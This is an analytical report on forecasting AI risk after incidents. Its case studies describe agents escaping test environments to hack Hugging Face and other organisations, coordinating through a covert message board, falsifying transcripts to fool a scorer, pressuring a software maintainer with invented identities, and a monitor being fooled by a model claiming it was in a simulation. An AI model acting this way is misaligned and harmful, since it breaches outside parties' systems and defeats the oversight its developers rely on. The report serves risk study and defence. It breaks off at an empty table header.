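# How an AI developer should update risk forecasts after an incident when there are no market prices

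## What is being forecast, and what would a market price have supplied?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models, release them to customers and have to forecast the dangers of those models. These forecasts influence whether a training run goes ahead, how tightly engineers confine a model during tests and who may use it afterwards. Some developers publish a summary of their forecasts as a risk rating, such as "very low" or "low". After an incident, the developer must decide how much to change its forecasts. An airline worried about fuel costs can look up a futures price, which traders have already adjusted for the latest news. There is no comparable price for the dangers of AI, so the developer has to weigh the evidence, combine its staff's judgements and track who was right itself.

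In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that a system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction) had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, recounts that the agents ran on OpenAI's models and had escaped from an internal test. In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a harmful unauthorised action outside its intended limits, and a near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. The same event can be both. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, but that a target with weaker security might have fared much worse.

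### Three quantities

A developer looking at such an event has at least three things to forecast, and they have different units.

One quantity to forecast is the rate of incidents, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred (runs, agent-hours, months). Two incidents in a thousand runs is a rate a thousand times higher than two in a million. Forecasts usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred per unit of exposure in comparable cases.

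A developer might also forecast the probability of a catastrophe within a stated period, which requires defining how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) put it at 70%. Other people use "catastrophe" only for a million deaths or for extinction, so their probabilities are for different events.

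The last is the probability that a capability jump, meaning a rise in what AI systems can do that is larger than expected from the earlier trend, happens by some date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has an index of models' ability to develop software exploits. Two 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, score far above the earlier trend on that index.

The same news can change these quantities by different amounts or in different directions. A developer who had already seen Epoch's scores would learn little about hacking ability from the Hugging Face attack, but more about how secure its test environments are.

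### Revising a probability

The standard arithmetic for revision is Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability that a forecaster held before taking new evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability held afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

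The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a developer assigns a 2% probability to the hypothesis that its way of confining agents has a general flaw. Then an agent escapes during a test. The developer estimates that such an escape had a 50% chance if the flaw exists and a 10% chance if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 49, or a probability of 5/54, about 9.3%. Of 1,000 developers in this position, 20 would have the flaw, and 10 of those would see an escape. Of the 980 without the flaw, 98 would also see an escape. So 10 of the 108 developers that see an escape would have the flaw, which is again 9.3%. Most of the escapes happen to developers without the flaw because there are so many more of them.

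Multiplying the 2% probability by five would have given 10%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails for larger priors. It turns 30% into 150%, while multiplying the odds by five gives 68%.

An incident usually provides several pieces of evidence at once. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* lists three reactions to the Hugging Face attack. It came sooner and looked more dramatic than expected, which is a reason for more worry. But a supposedly inferior Chinese cyber-defence seems to have coped, and nobody came to harm as far as anyone can tell, which are both reasons for less. The post calls the net effect indeterminate because it depends on how strong each piece of evidence is. With invented likelihood ratios of 5, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is exactly 1 and the forecast should not change. With 5, 0.8 and 0.8, the odds are multiplied by 3.2. Bayes' rule fixes the size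 of the revision once the ratios are chosen, but someone still has to choose them. Multiplying them also assumes that the observations are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed, which is doubtful here.

### What traders would have done

In a prediction market, people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if something happens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), if a contract pays $1 and trades at $0.60 in a liquid market, observers usually take the event to have a 60% chance. A liquid market has enough trading that its price quickly reflects new information and no single trader can easily move it.

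The price comes from demand and not from a panel of experts or a bookmaker, as Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explains. A trader who believes the true chance is 70% expects to gain ten cents on each contract bought at 60, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up until others disagree. In this way scattered pieces of private knowledge end up in one number. People who are right make money and people who are wrong lose it, which discourages posturing. And the number changes whenever someone learns something, at any hour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market in early 2026 on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month: several thousand people had put in $6 million, and the column's author thought they had probably reached the best probability that existing knowledge allowed. Even Westenberg,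 in *Why prediction markets are a sure sign*, of civilisational decay, a hostile essay, grants that markets do aggregate information. (How much better they do it than a well-run poll is another matter.)

Without a price, a developer needs a substitute for each of these services. Aggregation, which combines several people's forecasts into one, replaces the pooling. Scores replace profit and loss. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To replace the continuous revision, the developer must apply Bayes' rule deliberately and on a schedule.

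### Why there is no deep market in AI risk

Much of the relevant evidence is confidential. Toner calls it an open secret among AI developers that something like the Hugging Face attack was only a matter of time. Outsiders were less sure about the timing. Metaculus is a site where people post probabilities without staking money. By November 2025, 16 people had answered its question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). Their median date was November 2028, and the middle half of their distribution began in April 2027. An event that looks very much like the one they were forecasting happened in July 2026. One miss by 16 people proves little about their skill, but it is what one would expect if the informed people were not among them.

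Most of those informed people are not allowed to trade. In May 2026 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2026), charged a Google employee with using confidential data about search rankings to trade on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange. The alleged profit was about $1.2 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026). The law firm advises companies to forbid staff from trading on any subject connected with their employer. OpenAI had already dismissed someone for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Astral Codex Ten observes that insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly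 Hits OpenAI* notes that the platforms have courted insiders for their "signal". But insider trading can also reveal confidential information early. In 2023, researchers traded on a public statement about AI risk more than a week before its release, and the organisation behind it asked for the market to be deleted, according to *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement*.

Outcomes are also hard to define. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with at least two entries on the Hugging Face attack. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) describes a single rogue system and gives a date of 22 July, six days after the victim's own disclosure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) describes agents that coordinated for months and also attacked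 OpenAI. A contract that paid out based on the number of entries would have counted one event twice.

Contracts written with AI in mind have similar problems. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, offers one on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind will pause work for safety reasons. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* covers a pause on any model or "any other AI research", so a short halt to one small experiment might count. The developers' own releases are among the sources used to settle the contract. A question on Manifold, where people bet play money, has tighter wording. *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* specifies the company's minimum value, who must have activated the agent and the standard of proof, but it had attracted only seven traders by April 2026.

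Long horizons weaken the incentive further. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar due at the end of 2050 is worth about 39 cents at the end of 2026, so even a contract certain to pay a dollar then would trade far below a dollar unless the exchange paid interest on stakes. A contract on human extinction provides no incentive at all, because nobody would be left to collect. A self-interested trader would pay nothing for it whether the probability were 1% or 50%. A disaster large enough to break banks and exchanges would cause a milder version of this problem, since winning traders might not be paid.

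Betting on an event can also change whether it happens. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi shelved contracts on flight cancellations in July 2026 after critics warned that someone might force an airport to close to win a bet, and later returned with a narrower contract on one airport and two dates. Bettors have also tried to influence how an event is reported: The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* describes threats against a reporter whose account of a missile strike would decide their payout. An employee with money on whether an AI incident occurs could loosen a safeguard, or delay disclosure until after the contract expires. Even without manipulation, the developer's response to a price could distort it. If the price of an incident rose to 40% and the developer halted its riskiest runs in response, the incident might never happen. Traders who foresaw the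 halt would not have bid 40% in the first place, so the price would estimate the risk after the response, while the developer needs to know the risk without one.

Regulators and exchanges are wary too. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under the rule the CFTC proposed in June 2026, the agency would "likely" find contracts on unlawful activity contrary to the public interest. Vague settlement criteria or a particular risk of insider trading would also count against any contract. A market on AI systems breaking into other firms' computers could plausibly fail on all three grounds. Polymarket took down a market on nuclear detonations within hours, after nearly $1 million of trading, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

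### The markets that do exist

Public questions on AI incidents are not rare in 2026, but hardly anyone trades them. The Kalshi contract on a safety pause is the closest thing to a real-money market on developers' safety decisions. Kalshi (2024) reports a total volume of $27,258 since the market opened in December 2024, barely more than the $25,000 at which the exchange scrutinizes a single member's position. ClearMarket's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research before 2027?* reports a smaller total of about $5,000, with $4 traded on one day in June 2026. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* lists the price later that week and says that the developers' employees are banned from trading.

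The nearest equivalent for a capability jump is a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence before 2027. In June it had 504 traders and $78,000 of volume, according to Struct. It settles on what the company announces, which may differ from what its models can do. When Accrue checked in July, a Polymarket contract on criminal charges against an AI system had had no trades in the previous day.

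Elsewhere the stakes are play money or reputation. One Manifold question is whether a major AI lab will announce that the weights of one of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model) were stolen. Another is about a costly loss of control, and a third, which runs to the end of the century, is about when a rogue AI will cause a million deaths. A Metaculus question is whether it will be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July attack took OpenAI's weights. For contrast, BetaPoly's *AI bubble burst by...?* shows Polymarket's contract on a downturn in the AI industry.

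| Event | Source and date in 2026 | Probability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major developer pauses research for safety, before 2027 | Solflare, 8 June | 13% | $27,258 in total |
| Theft of a major developer's model weights, before 2027 | Manifold, 9 May | 41% | 36 traders |
| Loss of control costing over $100 million, in 2026 | Manifold, 9 May | 25% | 26 traders |
| Confirmation that the July agents took OpenAI's weights, before 2027 | Metaculus, 9 September | 7% | 14 forecasters |
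| AI industry downturn, by the end of 2026 | BetaPoly, 12 May | 27% | $2.2 million |

The weights question shows how thin trading distorts a price. One trader, apparently a bot, estimated a probability of 18% and bet 78 units of play money on "no". The bet moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%, still more than twice the trader's own estimate. In a liquid market, a bet of that size would not have moved the price, and a gap that wide would have attracted other traders. The price on the million-deaths question implies a 78% chance of such a disaster by 2100, but only eight traders have bet on it, too few for the price to be read as a forecast.

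Market prices for AI risks are scarce even though prediction markets attract plenty of money and forecasters are interested in AI. The Nation reports that traders exchanged more than $20 billion across all prediction markets in January 2026. Sport makes up more than 85% of the volume on Kalshi. The Metaculus question on the date of the first "weakly general" AI had about 1,700 forecasters in June.

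### Share prices and insurance premiums

Existing prices, such as company valuations, are a poor guide to the risk because they respond to too many other things. When the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, an instrument tracking the company's expected value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two, according to a later *Mantic Monday* column from Astral Codex Ten. That shock was political, but a safety incident would also affect the price through guesses about revenue and lawsuits. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake, so the price does not reflect harm to everyone else beyond that point. A capability jump may even raise both the share price and the danger.

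Insurance premiums are closer to a risk forecast, since an insurer estimates the chance of a loss. But a premium reflects only the losses the policy names, up to its limit. If a policy pays at most $100 million, its premium is the same whether the worst case costs $200 million or ends in mass death. The premium also includes the insurer's costs and profit, and insurers usually set it once a year.

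## What does an incident report reveal, and what does it leave unknown?

Without a market price, a developer has to work mostly from incident reports, both its own and other people's. An event is reported only if somebody detects it, decides that it counts as an incident, and discloses it. The number of reports therefore depends on the risk and on how hard people look, what they count as an incident, and how willing they are to publish.

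The number of incident reports can rise almost fivefold with no change in risk. Suppose AI agents take 20 harmful unauthorised actions in each of two years. In the first year, developers detect half of them, class 60% of those as incidents and disclose half of those incidents, so there are 20 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 reports. Then a well-known case makes developers more careful. In the second year, they detect 90% of the actions, class 80% of those as incidents and disclose them all, which gives about 14 reports. The count can also hide a rise in risk. If agents took twice as many harmful actions while developers disclosed half as large a share of incidents, the number of reports would stay the same.

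When applying Bayes' rule, a developer should treat the report as the evidence, including everything that had to happen for it to appear. The developer should estimate how probable such a report was at that moment if the risk had not changed. It may have been quite probable if several organisations were searching their old logs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report describes how, on 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplies software packages. The service gradually turned into a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way through it to the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity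 evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the service out, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the holes they knew of, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response were unaware of the message board and its significance.

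The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July and concerned its own systems. Its staff made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Detection partly worked, since alerts went off and people investigated them, but the larger failure was in classification. So a tally of AI incidents on 6 July might have been empty, although agents had first got out to the internet six weeks earlier.

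OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

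These figures are unusually detailed, but they cover a narrow window. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the scope as 7 to 13 July. The investigators give 26 June as the formal start but say that virtually all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the episodes in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The three researchers spent six days on site with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". The data lacked some of the investigated agents' communication. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale.

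OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might deter other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their findings, and the message records are strong evidence that the agents collaborated. But the investigation does not show how often milder versions of the same behaviour occurred, because OpenAI had not asked the investigators to find that out.

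Some milder incidents became public in September. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes how OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, which OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters did. Reuters then found ten more websites that agents had used to leave each other messages, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing cases in order of severity and had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. That may well be true, but reviewing cases in that order means that the public count of less severe events reflects what journalists happened to find.

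### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. Six of them, four against the same target, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so without the review there would probably have been no report.

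The late July reports are much weaker evidence of a sudden rise in risk than they appear to be. Two leading developers disclosed break-ins within ten days of each other, but the first disclosure partly prompted the second, and Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April.

The first scan had also left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. In its September reassessment, Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

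Finding the four known incidents again rules out a very poor search but not a mediocre one. If a search has probability *r* of catching each incident, independently of the others, its chance of catching all four is *r*⁴. For a search that misses one incident in five on average, this is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The test is weaker still if the searchers designed their filters with those four incidents in mind. The count also leaves out events that don't meet the severity condition, so the 9.2 million could include milder ones. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that models had exploited various faults in the company's internal test environments without compromising anything outside them.

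The two searches also aren't comparable as measures of exposure. The wider one included training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of subordinate agents, most of which may have offered little opportunity for this kind of incident. Dividing four by 481 million gives a very different rate from dividing three by 141,006, and the next section discusses which denominator to use.

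### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same weeks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

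The case AISI describes can be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity. Anthropic's cases can be counted as four incidents or seven runs. If a developer compares its own count of runs with someone else's count of incidents, the result will be meaningless.

| Case | Took place (2026) | Found | Disclosed | How it came to light |
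|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with precursors from May | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | The victim's own disclosure, then an alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | Preparing transcripts for METR |
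| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | An alert about outgoing data |

These incidents occurred over seven months, but there was a burst of disclosures from mid-July onwards. Public databases can add a further delay. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, though Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins on 30 July.

### How Anthropic's interpretation changed

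The facts of Anthropic's first three incidents hardly changed between July and September, but the company's explanation of them did. On 30 July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models mostly wrote in their reasoning that the systems they found were part of the simulation. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism.

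By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In its September reassessment, it calls the alignment problems biased reasoning, meaning that models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also writes that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what the models said they believed.

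The change came from better methods. Anthropic's staff restarted the models from points partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the staff made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. When the staff showed fresh copies of the same model individual outputs from the run without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The restarts also undid one of the reassuring findings from July, because the model that had stopped by itself went on attacking in most of its reruns. Its good behaviour may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, since it attacked much less often when the staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

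The September account is not final either. Anthropic's analysis of the models' internal activity gave only weak evidence, its staff have so far examined the fourth incident only briefly, and METR is to carry out an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. Anthropic still maintains that the incidents are severe cases of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment.

A developer's first update after an incident should therefore be provisional, and the developer should store it in a form that it can undo. Suppose it gave a 10% probability in July to the hypothesis that a model will knowingly attack real systems to finish a task. The July account seemed only slightly more likely if this was true, so the developer used a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raised the probability to 14%. After reading the September account, it decides that the evidence as a whole deserves a ratio of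 6. It should go back to the original 10% and apply the 6, which gives 40%. Multiplying the 14% by a further 6 would give 50%, because it would count the same runs twice. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Three readings by one company are too few to show that second accounts always describe a more serious problem than first ones. But if a developer comes to expect that early accounts understate the problem, it should raise its forecast immediately, because a forecast it expects to raise next month is already too low.

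### Propensity, containment and monitoring

An incident of this kind happens only when a model attempts something harmful (propensity), the barriers around it let the attempt through (containment), and nobody stops it in time (monitoring). A developer can learn different things about each part from the 2026 cases.

The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence on containment. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal. The evidence on propensity is harder to interpret. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those evaluations, and about 1,200 used the message board. That fraction doesn't cleanly measure the model's willingness to misbehave, because agents recruited each other and agents that never found the board had less opportunity. The type of task also mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that 93%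 of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the evaluation, that none of its models had solved before the incident.

OpenAI has one finding that changes in detection cannot easily explain. Unauthorised communication between agents increased over the course of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI's staff checked the early and late records with the same improved monitor, so the increase is probably real.

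Anthropic's cases provide almost no evidence about whether its models can break out of a sealed environment, because the path to the internet was open. They are much more informative about what the models are inclined to do. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. To monitor evaluations, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. It has since tested newer monitors on the old runs. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted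 the model's claim to be in a simulation.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. The barrier between the test environment and AISI's other systems held, but no agent attacked it, so a developer should not count this as a success for containment. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Nine of the ten problem runs involved Mythos 5, one involved Sol, and none involved the other five models. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not nine independent observations, because some agents picked up accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to think that the task had no legitimate solution, although AISI saw the same behaviour in runs without that fault. AISI's monitoring raised the alarm three days after the activity began.

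All three organisations had switched off safeguards that normally come with the released products, so the cases are limited evidence about ordinary customers. Separating the model's tendency to make an attempt from the chance that the attempt gets out also helps in judging a fix. If a developer reduces the chance that an attempt gets out from 100% to 1%, and nothing else changes, it will have a hundredth as many incidents, but the model will be just as likely to make attempts. The developer should therefore greatly lower its forecast of incidents, but not its forecast of what would happen if somebody stole the model.

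### Which events must be reported

In the United States, the main rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with thresholds that range from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

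Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack qualifies for compulsory reporting. Writing in July, they did not know whether the agents had concealed anything. METR and Redwood's researchers later found falsified transcripts, which make deception easier to argue, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could dispute whether a scorer is a control. The catastrophe condition is harder to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Anthropic's incidents look even less likely to qualify, because the company found no attempt to evade oversight. A database built only from compulsory reports could therefore omit all of these incidents, and a forecaster who relied on it would undercount the summer's incidents.

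The EU Code of Practice requires more from the developers that sign it than the American laws do, which Arnold and Llerena describe as requiring little more than a date and a short summary. Signatories must report "serious incidents" within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The reports must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis.

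Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has an interest in lighter duties, but Anthropic's case supports it on this point. Fifteen days after 24 July, Anthropic would presumably still have reported an operational failure. It took 47 days to reach its more critical reading. The Code's four-weekly updates are a sensible remedy, provided that whoever keeps the data replaces the first version with the latest one.

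The more serious disagreement is about near misses. The Forum would leave companies to share them voluntarily, arguing that broad legal duties bury important reports among trivial ones and make companies less candid. Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover the events that would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, even if no one was harmed. Their criterion is better for forecasting, because a record that starts at serious harm omits most of the events a developer could learn from early. But the Forum is right that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. Any change in the definition will also make the counts jump, so a developer should note the date of the change and avoid comparing counts from before and after it.

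Each company largely decides for itself which incidents to report. The Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information on any such framework. In September, OpenAI told ITPro that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that the company was working on one.

Older industries can estimate how many incidents they miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which found that reports to the US aviation regulator covered 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. An analyst with 910 reports can therefore infer about 1,000 collisions. Anthropic's first scan found three of the four incidents now known, so its coverage was at most 75%, even though the events were severe, the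 records were the company's own, and a competitor's disclosure a few days earlier had shown what to look for.

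## How can an incident rate be estimated from a handful of events?

A developer that has found three incidents in its logs can divide three by the exposure to get a rate. But with so few events, the same conditions could easily have produced one incident or five by chance. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with pumps and valves that rarely fail, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003) explains the usual way of handling it. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding what to count and what to divide by is harder, and with AI incidents those choices can change the estimated rate by a factor of thousands.

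### Updating a rate

If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure, the number n that occur in an exposure T follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = (λT)^n e^(−λT) / n!

The developer doesn't know λ, so it needs a prior distribution over the possible values. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the data, which varies with λ as λ^n e^(−λT). The product is λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+T)λ), which is the density of another gamma distribution, up to a constant:

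prior Gamma(a, b) → posterior Gamma(a + n, b + T), with mean (a + n)/(b + T)

A Gamma(*a*, *b*) prior works like a record of *a* imaginary incidents in *b* units of exposure. The developer updates it by adding the real incidents to *a* and the real exposure to *b*. If the developer expected one incident per 100,000 runs and gave that estimate as much weight as 100,000 runs of data, its prior would be Gamma(1, 100,000). If it then found three incidents in 141,006 runs, as Anthropic did in its first scan, the posterior mean would be 4/241,006, or about 1.7 per 100,000.

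A developer without a prior opinion can use the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson rate is Gamma(0.5, 0), equivalent to having already seen half an incident in zero runs. The statistician Harold Jeffreys chose it so that the result would not depend on whether the analyst works with the rate or with another measure, such as the average gap between incidents. Anthropic's figures, three incidents in 141,006 runs, give a posterior of Gamma(3.5, 141,006). Its mean is 2.5 per 100,000 runs, and there is a 90% probability that the rate lies between 0.8 and 5.0. The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom because three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

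The same distribution gives the chance of another incident. The probability of no incidents in the next S runs is ((b + T)/(b + T + S))^(a + n), where a and b are the prior's parameters. For 50,000 more runs under unchanged conditions, this is (141,006/191,006)^3.5, or 35%, so the chance of at least one incident is 65%. Assuming a rate of exactly 2.5 per 100,000 would give 71%. The 65% figure is better because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is low and Anthropic was unlucky.

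When each run either contains an incident or doesn't, the developer can estimate a probability per run instead. The number of affected runs then follows a binomial distribution, and the matching prior is a beta distribution, Beta(c, d). After n affected runs out of N, the posterior is Beta(c + n, d + N − n), with mean (c + n)/(c + d + N). The Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). For very rare events, the two methods give almost identical estimates. The beta method is the right one for the UK institute's ten problem runs out of 122. With the Jeffreys prior, it gives a mean of 10.5/123, or 8.5%, and a 90% interval of about 5% to 13%.

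### When nothing has happened

A developer often has no incidents to count, for example after it has fixed a fault. Seeing no incidents in T runs does not mean the rate is zero. If the true rate were 3/T, the chance of seeing none would be about e^(−3), or 5%, so the "rule of three" takes 3/T as an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate. Using the Jeffreys prior instead gives a mean estimate of 0.5/T and a less cautious 95% upper limit of about 1.9/T.

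Five of the seven models in the UK institute's evaluation had no problems in a combined 44 runs, so the upper limit on the group's problem rate is 3/44, about 7%. For a single model with nine clean runs, the same rule gives an upper limit of 33%, and an exact calculation gives 28%. Claude Mythos 5 had problems in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. A model with the same problem rate would still get through nine runs cleanly about 12% of the time, so nine clean runs are encouraging but don't show that a model is safer than Mythos 5.

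Clean runs are also a slow way to check a repair. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's record changes its test environments and then completes 20,000 runs without an incident. The upper limit on its incident rate is 15 per 100,000, six times the estimate from before the repair. Even 141,006 clean runs after the repair would be only moderately good evidence of an improvement, because the chance of such a streak with no improvement is (1/2)^3.5, or about 9%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 191,000 runs. Engineers can check the repair much faster by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and a direct test can show within an afternoon whether they now are. The developer still needs incident counts to detect faults that nobody has thought to test for.

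### Which activity is the exposure?

Anthropic's wider search found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts. With a Jeffreys prior, this gives 0.9 incidents per 100 million transcripts, about 2,650 times lower than the rate from the first scan. The 90% intervals for the two estimates are far apart. More data on the incidents would not reconcile them, because these intervals account for chance but not for a different choice of denominator.

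| Count and exposure | Rate per 100,000 | 90% interval | What it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
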